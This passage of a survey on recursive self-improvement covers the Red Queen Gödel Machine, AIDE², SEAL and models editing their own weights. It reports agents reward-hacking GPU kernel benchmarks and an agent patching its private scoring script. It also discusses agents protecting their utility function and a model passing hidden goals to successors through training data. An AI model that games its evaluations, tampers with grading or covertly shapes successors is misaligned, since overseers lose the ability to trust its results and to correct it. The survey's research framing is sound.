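2. During the epoch, meta-agents rewrite the workspaces, including the reviewers inside them. The rewritten reviewers are challengers for the frozen reviewer's place.
3. The outer loop tests reviewers on a ground-truth anchor, a fixed set of 100 papers with known human decisions, half of them acceptances.
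4. At the checkpoint, the best challenger replaces the frozen reviewer if it has done better on the anchor. In a tie, the old reviewer stays.
5. After a replacement, the outer loop erases every score that depended on the old reviewer. The new one grades old writers again when the search returns to them.

A workspace can't raise its writer's score by making its own reviewer more lenient, because the frozen reviewer does the grading.

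To allow for luck, step 4 compares cautious estimates of the reviewers' accuracy, each the 5th percentile of a Beta distribution. Suppose the frozen reviewer got 75 of 100 papers right and a challenger got 9 of its first 10 right. The challenger's raw accuracy is higher, but its cautious estimate is about 0.64, compared with 0.67 for the frozen reviewer, so the frozen reviewer stays. If the challenger's record reaches 85 right out of 100, its estimate rises to 0.78 and it replaces the frozen reviewer.

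Erasing the old scores was essential. When Iacob and colleagues kept them, a new reviewer barely changed the ranking of the archive, with a correlation of at least 0.90 between the rankings before and after. Old scores had similarly kept unsafe versions in use in the experiments with programs that check permissions.

Regrading old work takes a lot of compute, so the checkpoints get further apart, coming after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on. A run of 12,288 evaluations requires at most 16,383 regradings. If the reviewer could change after every evaluation, the limit would be about 75 million.

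### Higher acceptance from AI reviewers

Iacob and colleagues compared writers from RQGM with a writer from a similar search that kept its evaluator fixed. Each writer produced 100 papers from titles and abstracts, and four AI reviewers judged them:

| Reviewer | Fixed-evaluator writer | RQGM writer, similar cost | Best RQGM writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| From Hyperagents (DGM-H) | 12% | 43% | 40% |
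| From the fixed-evaluator search (HGM-H) | 64% | 81% | 86% |
| From RQGM | 10% | 29% | 31% |
| Average | 21.8% | 38.8% | 40.5% |

The best writer took about five times as many tokens to find as the fixed-evaluator writer, but its average score was less than two points higher than that of the RQGM writer found with fewer tokens.

One of the four reviewers came from the same search as the winning writers, which might have given them an advantage. Without that reviewer, the averages are 25.7% for the fixed-evaluator writer and 43.7% for the best RQGM writer, so most of the lead remains. But the baseline may have been weak, because its frozen evaluator, the Sakana reviewer, accepted only one of its 100 test papers and so probably gave the search little information.

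No human experts read the papers, and the AI reviewers disagree so much that their acceptance rates for the best writer range from 5% to 86%. The result shows that RQGM's writers are better at satisfying several of these reviewers, but not that their papers are better science. Many of the edits that produced the best writer are practical, such as returning plain text and setting a longer target length. A later edit added rules against claiming more than the evidence supports.

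The results for mathematical proofs are weaker. On 20 Olympiad problems, the best RQGM prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, against 4.07 for a human-designed system. Without the grader that evolved alongside it, the averages were 4.03 and 4.08.

### Correcting reviewers that were too lenient

The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted 45% of human papers but between 64% and 86% of AI papers. RQGM corrects this kind of leniency by changing what it rewards in a reviewer. When a new reviewer takes over, the AI papers that the old one had accepted form an adversarial pool, and later challengers earn credit for rejecting them. A challenger's score is

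$$Q = \frac{p_+}{2} + \frac{p_-}{4} + \frac{r}{4}$$

where $p_+$ is its accuracy on the anchor papers that humans accepted, $p_-$ its accuracy on those that humans rejected, and $r$ the share of the pool that it rejects. A reviewer that rejects everything scores 0 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and so does one that accepts everything. A reviewer that is right about 70% of the accepted papers and 90% of the rejected ones, and rejects 70% of the pool, scores 0.75.

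The search then selected a reviewer that accepted 32% of human papers and about 30% of those by RQGM's writers. This reviewer was less accurate on held-out human papers than the lenient one, at 80% compared with 88%, and it now accepts too few of them, since half of the papers in the test set had been accepted. The method also treats every paper in the pool as deserving rejection, regardless of its quality. Similar acceptance rates are fair only if the AI papers are about as good as the human ones, and nobody has checked that.

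An evaluator can also be selected without being very useful. RQGM beat its fixed-evaluator baseline on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, where the evaluator is a code reviewer. Every evolved reviewer except the last accepted at least 80% of the patches that failed the tests. The last one accepted only 21% of them, but also only 35% of the patches that passed. By then the search had produced its best coder, so the reviewers' verdicts probably contributed little. Evolving both roles at once may have helped more, since 83% of the accepted code changes affected code that the coder and the reviewer share.

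### How the two machines approve a new standard

A Gödel machine can adopt a new utility function only after proving that the change scores higher under its present one. Similarly, RQGM can adopt a new evaluator only if it does better on the anchor. Both test the candidate against a standard it can't influence. This prevents the mistake of Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent, which installs a utility function that always returns the maximum. In RQGM, for example, a reviewer that accepts everything would give each writer a perfect score but get half of the anchor papers wrong.

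Once a Gödel machine has replaced its utility function, it uses the new function to evaluate the next replacement, whereas RQGM evaluates every new reviewer against the same human decisions, without input from the outgoing reviewer. If the comparisons were exact, each replacement would raise the number of correct answers on the anchor, so an anchor of 100 papers would allow at most 100 replacements. The adversarial pool loosens this rule, because a quarter of the score then depends on papers that change with each replacement.

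Both machines also preserve any mistakes in their standard. A Gödel machine protects its utility function even if it is badly written, and RQGM favours reviewers that reproduce any biases in the human decisions. In *who evaluates the evaluator*, a less technical account of the system, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the anchor limits evaluators to what it can measure. They hope to use the anchor mainly as a safeguard and add other objectives, as they did with the pool.

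### Whether the agents have a utility function of their own

In RQGM, the evaluator that agents can rewrite is mostly a prompt. The first reviewer was told to read the paper carefully and decide whether a top conference should accept it. The strictest later version requires a clear contribution, sound methods and claims that the evidence supports, and it warns against being swayed by fluent writing. A language model applies these criteria and answers "accept" or "reject". Rewriting has made the criteria more specific but hasn't turned them into a utility function, which would assign numbers to outcomes. The formulas that count verdicts and compare versions are in the outer loop, which the agents can't edit.

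The evaluator is also separate from the agent's decision process. The frozen reviewer affects which writers survive, but a writer doesn't have to consult it while writing. Some agents do check their own work. The best prover's lineage added a second pass by an adversarial checker, but a later rewrite turned off the revision pass by default so that the prover would stop rewriting sound drafts.

Omohundro expected agents to protect their utility function, but RQGM replaced its code reviewer 11 times in the DeepSWE run. This is only weak evidence against his prediction, because the agents had no way to prevent a replacement.

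An evaluator would be the agent's own explicit utility function only if the agent's code predicted how the evaluator would score several possible actions and took the one with the best expected score. RQGM allows this in principle, since the parts of a workspace can use each other's code, but none of the edits that Iacob and colleagues list for their best agents does this.

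## AIDE² and how much of the gain comes from the model

An agent that runs a search seems more likely to contain code that compares the expected scores of actions, because it has to keep deciding which candidate to work on next. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that improves an agent of this kind. The agent receives working code and a metric, such as the accuracy of a machine learning model, and tries to raise the metric within a fixed budget.

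### How AIDE² keeps or rejects a rewrite

The starting agent builds a tree of candidate programs. At each step it drafts a new candidate, repairs a broken one, or improves the one with the highest score so far. It gets only a public score for each candidate. When the budget runs out, it submits one program per task, and the outer loop scores these programs on private data. An agent's grade is its average private score across all tasks.

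The outer loop keeps a rewrite only if its grade is higher than the best so far. About a quarter of the graded rewrites it rejected had raised the public score but not the private one. The budget covers both model calls and the cost of running candidates, so a rewrite can't win by spending more.

A rewrite can change all of the agent's code, including how it picks candidates and what it remembers. The tasks, the budgets, the rule for keeping rewrites and the model (Google's Gemini 3 Flash) stay fixed.

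In the main run, however, a separate production agent does the editing. Engineers at the company Weco AI developed it over two years, and it runs on Claude Opus 4.7. The two agents have largely the same design, but the setup is closest to the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) in which a fixed agent does all the editing. In a separate test, Srikanth and colleagues used one of the evolved agents as the editor. Three runs of 50 steps ended with an average grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 when the production agent did the editing. Three runs each are too few to show which is the better editor, but there is no sign so far that a better research agent is also better at improving agents.

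### Seven rewrites in eight days

The main run lasted eight days, and the outer loop kept seven of the 99 proposed rewrites. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the production agent's 0.749. In two more runs, the outer loop kept two and four rewrites.

Srikanth and colleagues then compared agents on four benchmarks not used in the selection. ALE-Bench has optimization problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench has machine learning competitions, and FML-Bench has research codebases to improve. In the WeatherBench 2 task, agents improve the core of a physics-based weather model, which is unlike any of the selection tasks.

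| Agent | ALE-Bench (contest score) | MLE-Bench (percentile) | FML-Bench (improvement) | WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1,536 | 0.678 | 15.0% | 0.262 |
| Version 47 | 1,713 | 0.730 | 19.7% | 0.798 |
| Version 85, the last one kept | 1,790 | 0.722 | 19.9% | 0.793 |
| Production agent | 1,511 | 0.708 | 19.6% | 0.404 |

Version 85 is clearly ahead of the production agent on ALE-Bench, although the production agent did no better there than the starting agent. Version 85's leads on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench are small enough to be due to chance. WeatherBench 2 is a single task that each agent attempted three times. Both evolved versions found nearly the same improvement every time, while the production agent found a comparable one at most once.

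Many of the changes concern memory. The starting agent puts the full history of earlier candidates into every prompt that drafts or improves a program, so its prompts keep growing and sometimes exceed the model's limit, which ends the run. Version 85 instead includes a short summary of the original program and recent candidates, plus up to three recurring error messages if at least 15% of the candidates have bugs. By the end of a run, its prompts are about 7 times shorter than the starting agent's on MLE-Bench and about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench. Shorter prompts cost less, so the same budget can pay for more search steps.

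### Less reward hacking on an unfamiliar task

Srikanth and colleagues measured reward hacking with GPU kernels, small programs that do the heavy arithmetic in neural networks. An agent tries to make a kernel faster and sees only how fast it runs in isolation. The researchers then use the kernel to train a real network. They count it as reward hacking if a kernel that was more than 2% faster in isolation crashes or loses over half of its speedup during training.

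The starting agent did this in 55% of 38 combinations of kernel and network, version 47 in 39%, version 85 in 32%, and the production agent in 39%. Version 85 did it in 12 cases, down from the starting agent's 21, but its advantage over the production agent is only three cases.

Srikanth and colleagues point out that the loop never measured reward hacking. But it selected agents by their private scores, which favours solutions that work beyond the visible test, so the drop in reward hacking isn't very surprising. Version 85 also includes a warning in every code-writing prompt that private data will decide the score. Nobody has tested which rewrite lowered the rate.

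Another rewrite affected the grading. One task's private scoring script failed on every test case if any case failed, and version 85 contains a patch that prevents this. The patch repairs a real fault, which the agent could have exploited instead. The patch also means the agent's code could change how the private scoring ran, which the separation of public and private scores was supposed to prevent.

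### Whether the new search policy is a step toward explicit maximization

Version 85 gives each candidate one of five strategy labels, such as "conservative" or "aggressive rewrite". At each step it chooses a strategy and improves the best candidate with that label, instead of always improving the highest-scoring candidate as before. In 70% of steps it chooses the strategy with a formula like the one GPT-4 wrote in the STOP experiments, which adds a bonus to the average score of rarely tried options. In the other 30% it chooses at random, favouring strategies that have produced a high score. Every five steps, it also takes the best candidate overall and improves it with a different strategy, in case the current one has stopped producing gains.

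This is a small step toward explicit maximization. The starting agent already chose by comparing numbers, but it used only the scores of existing candidates. The new formula adds a bonus for what a strategy might still produce. But it only ranks five general strategies and doesn't predict the result of any particular edit, and the language model still writes every candidate. As in STOP, people had written the explicit scoring into the starting program, and rewriting refined it.

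More calculation didn't always help. A rule that adjusted exploration to how much the scores varied lowered the grade by 0.080, and the outer loop rejected it. The outer loop also rejected a rule that passed the results of later candidates back to their ancestors, as many game-playing programs do. The agent with that rule scored 0.004 below the best agent, a difference within the noise.

Version 85 also computes a penalty that has no effect. When it chooses which program to submit, it penalizes candidates whose scores are far from the median of the top group, to avoid picking a lucky result. The penalty never changes the order of the candidates, and when the researchers replayed the held-out runs, it never changed a choice. An explicit maximizer's choices have to depend on the numbers it computes, so the penalty isn't evidence of one, though someone reading the code might mistake it for a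 cautious utility function.

### Where a stronger model leaves less to gain

AIDE² ran its research agents on a fairly cheap model. A stronger model may benefit less from the code around it. An early sign of this came when Robeyns and colleagues tested SICA on AIME, a maths competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. OpenAI's o3-mini alone scores 87% and 79% on these at its highest reasoning effort, the setting for how much it thinks before answering. SICA, which could call o3-mini as a sub-agent, averaged only 76% across the two.

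In many runs, SICA's main agent simply passed the question to o3-mini. Some of SICA's rewrites added steps meant to encourage careful reasoning, and Robeyns and colleagues suspect that these steps interrupted reasoning the model had already learned to do.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine's results on the coding benchmark DeepSWE show how the benefit can shrink as one model thinks longer. Iacob and colleagues compared its best coder with plain GPT-6 Astra, which ran in mini-swe-agent, the minimal scaffold that the search had started from. All of the coders used the same model:

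| Coder | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-6 Astra | 68.8% | 76.8% | 83.0% |
| Search with a fixed evaluator | 75.0% | 78.6% | 82.1% |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | 82.1% | 85.7% | 85.7% |

The test has only 28 tasks, so each is worth 3.6 points. The evolved coder's lead over the plain model is nearly four tasks at low effort and less than one at high effort. Going from low to high effort adds 14 points for the plain model but only about 4 for the evolved coder, so the evolved code and the extra thinking seem to help with many of the same tasks.

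The search ran at low effort, though, so it didn't select for edits that help a model that thinks for longer. The plain model also failed only about five tasks at high effort, which left little room to improve. More thinking didn't help with those tasks, as the plain model scored 80.4% at both settings above high.

### Moving an evolved scaffold to another model

If code edits only made up for the weaknesses of one model, they would stop helping when the model changed. Zhang and colleagues tested this by running the DGM's starting agent and its best SWE-bench agent on models that the search hadn't used.

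Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Mendel Gödel Machine*. Their system uses the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search but gives an agent more evidence when it edits itself. Usually an agent sees the record of one failed task. In the Mendel Gödel Machine, it may instead see its own records from two tasks, which can reveal a recurring weakness, or compare its record with that of an agent from another lineage on the same task. In the second case, it tries to work out what the other agent did better and adapt that, rather than copying the other agent's code.

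| Search | Model | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM, 200 tasks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| DGM, 200 tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| DGM, 200 tasks | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Mendel, 60 tasks | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (used in the search) | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| Mendel, 60 tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| Mendel, 60 tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 75.0% |

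All of these scores are on SWE-bench Verified. The evolved scaffolds raised every model's score, sometimes by more than they raised the score of the model used in the search. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored no higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the DGM's starting scaffold but almost ten points higher in the evolved one, apparently because it needed better tools to outperform the older model.

The size of these gains partly reflects how bad the starting scaffolds were. Zhang and colleagues deliberately made theirs simple. In the Mendel experiments, DeepSeek-V4-Pro started 23 points behind the much smaller Qwen model. The starting scaffold probably suited DeepSeek badly, and much of the 30-point gain from the evolved scaffold may have come from fixing that.

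The Mendel Gödel Machine's most striking results are on Polyglot. With the Qwen model, its score on 60 tasks rose from 50.8% to 93.2%, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9% with the same number of tests and edits. Without comparisons between lineages, the Mendel Gödel Machine reached only 74.6%. Liu and colleagues then ran the evolved scaffold with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and solved 96.9% of the full benchmark. This score alone doesn't show how much the scaffold contributed, because a strong model might also do well on Polyglot with a much simpler scaffold.

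In one case, better code raised the score more than a much stronger model did. Srikanth and colleagues reran ALE-Bench with a larger budget of $20 per attempt. Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with version 85 of their agent, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 with the starting agent. On MLE-Bench, switching Fable 5 from the starting agent to version 85 made no clear difference. The code seems to matter most in long searches, where it determines what the model sees and which candidates get more of the budget.

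### How far a minimal scaffold gets

If strong models needed elaborate scaffolds, they should do badly with mini-swe-agent. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified for both mini-swe-agent and the paper's own system, which adds very little to it. The system's opening prompt includes a note that the model can write its own tools as small scripts, and after each step the model gets a reminder to consider whether a new tool would help.

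| Model | mini-swe-agent | Live-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% |

Letting each model write its own tools raised its score by 3 to 5 points, while replacing the weakest model with the strongest raised the score by about 14. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, Live-SWE-agent solved 45.8% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5. SWE-agent, which has nearly 7,000 lines of human-written code, solved 43.6% with the same model.

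The models wrote tools such as file editors and code searches. For a project that catalogues books, one model wrote a script that displays library records in readable form. Live-SWE-agent discards these tools after each task, even the useful ones.

A model has to be fairly capable to benefit from this freedom. On a sample of 50 tasks, GPT-5 nano fell from 44% to 14%, because it misunderstood the purpose of the tools and often got stuck in a loop. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 62% to 76% on the same sample but gained only about 5 points on the full benchmark, so luck probably explains part of the larger gain.

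Lasting edits can still help a strong model in a minimal scaffold. Ren and colleagues applied their method, ELITE, to mini-swe-agent with Claude Opus 5.5. After six accepted rewrites, its score on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks rose from 71.7% to 83.3%. The agent also gained 8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 6 on Polyglot. This was a single run, and with only 60 tasks, the SWE-bench Pro gain could be partly luck. But it is some of the best evidence that code edits remain useful with a strong model, because people already used the starting scaffold and ELITE chose its edits without seeing benchmark results.

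### Choosing edits before testing them

Besides ELITE, in which a language model chooses edits by reading the code, Ren and colleagues tried a version that tested seven candidates in each round and kept the one with the highest score. It did better than ELITE on SWE-bench Pro, where the testing took place, but worse on the other two benchmarks:

| Method, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
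|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Keep the highest-scoring candidate | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

The DGM gained almost 27 points on the benchmark used in its search and nothing on the others, so selecting by test score can evidently produce edits that help little beyond one benchmark. The version that keeps the highest-scoring candidate was run only once, so its exact scores are less certain. ELITE cost about $8 per run, compared with $45 for the DGM. With another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE reached 45.6% on SWE-bench Pro, against 50.0% for the DGM, but it again did better on the other benchmarks.

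Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, replace some of the testing with a formula instead of a model's judgement. Their program describes each proposed edit with nine numbers, $X$. One is the success rate of the agent being edited, and the other eight summarize the text of the edit. It predicts the new agent's success rate as

$$\hat{v}(X) = w^\top X + b$$

The program first tests 96 edits to find the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. In each of the next 24 rounds, a language model proposes eight edits, and the program tests only the one with the highest predicted score. This outer loop is closer to a textbook maximizer than the DGM's, because it predicts each option's result before acting and picks the option with the best prediction. But people wrote the formula, and the agent doesn't use it to solve tasks.

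The formula's predictions only weakly matched the measured results, with a rank correlation between 0.18 and 0.34, where 1 would mean it put the edits in exactly the right order. On HumanEval+, a benchmark of short Python problems, GPT-4o scored 87.0% with the formula and 85.1% with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's method of choosing which agent to edit, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 86.6% with the formula and 86.5% without it. The formula didn't reduce total testing either, since Darzi and colleagues gave both methods the same number of tests and used over 80% of the formula's tests to fit it.

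The same experiments show how editing the code compares with changing the model. On HumanEval+, both models started at about 82%, so changing the model made almost no difference, while the edits added 4 to 6 points. On Polyglot, the edits raised GPT-4o from 22.0% to 28.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 57.4% to 65.2%. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model about a year newer, added 35 points without any edits.

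## Agents that change the learned model itself

Switching to a stronger model often raises an agent's score more than editing its scaffold does. An agent could therefore gain a lot by improving its own model, but it would also be changing the part that makes its choices. It could write faster training code, write its own training data, or change the weights directly. Ren and colleagues note that improving the model is slower and harder to undo than improving the scaffold, but that the gains last longer and carry over to more tasks.

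### AlphaEvolve: faster code for training

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind coding agent that searches for better algorithms. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a workflow in which a programmer supplies instructions, starting code and an evaluator, a program that scores other programs. Gemini language models write variants of the code, the evaluator scores them, and the system keeps only the best correct ones to build on in later rounds. The goal is therefore outside the language models. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides the evaluator.

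AlphaEvolve improved a kernel that Google uses to multiply large matrices when training Gemini. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the new version ran 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it sped up the training of the models it depends on.

The two figures imply that this kernel took up only about 5% of the training time. A kernel that runs 23% faster does the same work in 1/1.23, or 81%, of the time. That saves 19% of the kernel's time, or about 1% of the total training time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5%, so AlphaEvolve has to keep finding other parts of the process to speed up for the gains to continue.

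AlphaEvolve sped up one implementation of FlashAttention, a common kernel, by up to 32.5%, and a scheduling rule it wrote recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that a circuit the system designed is now part of the next generation of Google's AI chips, and that the payments company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest models. An update to the product announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) says that AlphaEvolve became generally available in July 2026.

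Anthropic tests its models on a similar task, speeding up the code that trains a small network. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reports that the average speedup rose from 3x with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to 52x with Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

A faster kernel computes the same products, so training produces much the same network in less time. Developers can use the time they save to train a more capable model, but the kernel doesn't influence that model's goals.

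### SEAL: models that write their own training data

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, let a model influence the content of its training. Their method, SEAL, has the model write "self-edits", which are training examples, instructions for how to train, or both. In the main experiment, the model has to learn the facts in a short passage:

1. The model reads the passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it.
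2. A standard training program fine-tunes the model on the passage and the statements, which changes its weights.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The outer loop compares several self-edits for each passage and trains the model to write more like the one that led to the best answers.

The last step teaches the model to write better study notes. Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds of it on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, and then measured its accuracy on new passages:

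| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the untrained model's notes | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and notes by SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

When SEAL trained on one passage at a time, learning to write better notes added about 7 points. With 200 passages, it added only about 3, and most of the improvement came from having notes at all. Part of SEAL's advantage may be that it learned to write more detailed notes, since prompting a model for longer ones also helps.

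In another experiment, a small Llama model chose how to train itself for visual puzzles. It could rotate or flip the examples and set the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. SEAL's choices led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before it learned to choose. But the test had only eight puzzles with five attempts each, so these rates amount to 29 and 8 successes out of 40. Zweiger and colleagues had also picked puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings, and it solved all of them with settings chosen by people.

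SEAL takes a lot of computation because testing each self-edit means fine-tuning and running a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. A round with 50 passages and five self-edits for each would take two to three hours if the tests ran one after another. The model also gradually forgets earlier passages as it learns new ones.

Every passage also needs a set of questions. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write these itself, but it would then be graded on its own questions and might learn to write easy ones. They also suggest training a SEAL model to write the data for pretraining later models.

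The model writes the notes, but gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, still determines how each weight changes, and the outer loop provides the score used to select the notes. In principle, a model could pass on goals fairly directly by writing training data about how its successor should behave, and the quiz scores might not reveal this. The successor would still learn those goals as tendencies stored in its weights, without a written utility function.

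### Direct edits to the weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) removed the training step. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to its own weights and asked it to improve at competition maths. In 1993, Schmidhuber described a network that modifies its own weights, but that network had to learn how to do it. Qwen instead worked out its edits by reasoning and wrote them as Python code.

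A session begins with the model's graded answers to 256 practice problems. At each turn, the model can run code that reads or changes the weights, answer practice problems with or without its current edit, or read its hidden states. Hidden states are the lists of numbers the network computes at each layer for each token (a word or part of a word). The model gets 200 code runs and 20 forward passes, where a forward pass here means one request to run the network and can cover more than a hundred answers.

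The session blocks any code that computes gradients, which ordinary training uses to decide how to change each weight. It also blocks edits to a few parts of the network, such as the output layer. The model reasons with the original weights throughout, so a bad edit can't impair its ability to fix the problem.

In one early session, answers had a limit of 4,096 tokens, and 80.5% of the model's practice answers ran out before finishing. Of those that finished, 96% were correct. The model concluded that its reasoning was sound but that it took too long to reach a conclusion. It compared its hidden states on 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers and took the direction $u$ from the average of one group to the average of the other, scaled to length 1. It then changed two matrices in layer 8 with this formula:

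$$W \leftarrow W - \alpha\,u u^{\top} W$$

Here $W$ is a weight matrix that produces the layer's output, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the output's component along $u$ that the edit removes. Suppose the output is (5, 10) and $u$ is (0.6, 0.8). The component along $u$ has size 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. With $\alpha$ = 0.05, the edit changes the output to (4.67, 9.56), which shrinks the component along $u$ by 5% to 10.45 and leaves the component at right angles to $u$ unchanged.

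The model had already tried similar edits in later layers, and they mostly made its answers worse. It found this out with paired tests, in which the original and edited versions answer the same problems with the same random seeds. For each problem $i$, let $d_i$ be the edited version's share of correct answers minus the original's. The test reports the average of these differences over $m$ problems, $\hat\delta$, and its standard error:

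$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(d_i-\hat\delta)^2}$$

If four problems give differences of 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5, the average gain is 25 points, but the standard error is 14. A useless edit could easily look good in a test this small. The layer 8 edit did well in three larger tests, so the model submitted it. On 490 new problems, with eight answers to each and a limit of 16,384 tokens, accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 58.3%.

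### A gain of 6.6 points and five withdrawn edits

Fan and colleagues then added a safeguard. Before the model submitted an edit, the framework tested it on 256 practice problems that the session couldn't otherwise use, and the model saw the result and decided whether to go ahead. They ran eight sessions this way. In three of them, the model's own tests rejected everything it tried, so it kept no edit. In two more, it withdrew its edit after the final check showed a gain of just 0.2 points. It submitted the other three:

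| Session | Edit | Gain in the final check | Gain on 490 new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raise a bias by 3.0 in 7 layers | 2.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 2 | Apply the formula above to layer 63, with $\alpha$ = 5 | 6.6 points | 4.0 points |
| 8 | Raise the same bias by 0.5 in 48 layers | 2.5 points | 6.6 points |

The gains in sessions 2 and 8 are too large to be luck, but the gain in session 1 may well be. The final check gave the edits from sessions 1 and 8 the same score, so it is only a rough filter. It also used a limit of 4,096 tokens, a quarter of the limit in the final evaluation.

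The best edit adds the same number to a setting in each of the 48 layers that use linear attention, a mechanism that keeps a running summary of the text so far. According to the explanation the model generated, this makes the summary fade faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often. In one case, the original model repeated a sentence 549 times and never answered, while the edited model solved the problem. But such loops accounted for only a small share of the unfinished answers, and most were simply too long. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell by 7.5 points, from 33.6% to 26.1%. Accuracy rose by about the same amount, so the edit probably helped mainly by letting the model finish.

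Fan and colleagues emphasize that the model in use only got better over the eight sessions. But each session started from the original weights, so later sessions didn't build on earlier ones. Three independent edits have a one in six chance of coming in order from worst to best.

None of these edits wrote a goal into the network or assigned values to outcomes. The task instructions specified what to improve, and the edits changed the network's settings slightly while leaving its parts the same. The model found a direction in its hidden states that separates two kinds of answers, which is a small step toward reading what its weights contain.

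### A damaged copy and the smaller models

In another task, Fan and colleagues replaced eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the model with strong random noise. The copy then got every maths problem wrong. They told the model only that some values were corrupted. It noticed that the largest weight in one matrix was 1,397 times the size of the median, while the ratio was no more than about 162 in any other matrix it checked. It then capped the extreme weights in that matrix and in 19 others.

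The repaired copy solved 33.0% of 200 new problems, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Capping only the damaged matrix would have brought it to 55.0%, so the 19 unnecessary changes lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points. The model had tested its repair only on text, but the repair also raised accuracy on image problems from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model.

The model did this work with its undamaged weights, so the experiment doesn't show that a damaged model can repair itself. The damage was also unusually easy to spot. In earlier trials, Fan and colleagues used noise less than a third as strong, and the network worked almost as well as before.

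Three smaller models from the same family failed at both tasks. The 2B model made no edits. About 90% of the code it wrote to edit its own weights failed, and at one point it described itself as a text model with no weights it could edit. The 4B model tested its edits on itself 17 times, and each time the edited version solved nothing. It kept adding changes and withdrew them only at the end. The 9B model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

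The 27B model stood out more for running useful tests and acting on the results than for its editing. That suggests the ability depends on general competence, but each smaller model had only one complete session per task, while the 27B model had more and was the only one to get the final check. It had one session on its own weights with the same token limit as the smaller models, and in that session it withdrew its edit.

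### How AI helps to build new models

AI systems already do much of the work of building their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship 8 times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges into its codebase, according to Fortune (2026). More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, so Anthropic later proposed other measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, including the share of AI research that AI performs.

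Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development in August 2026, up from none in February. Anthropic says Claude "led" work when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. For about 90% of the work, Claude does at least large parts under close direction. Around 30,000 agents were working on research and engineering.

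OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. In ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says that attempts to have models improve AI systems have brought minor gains over the years but no big creative leaps. In the same article, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute says he thinks AI companies are now much closer to those leaps.

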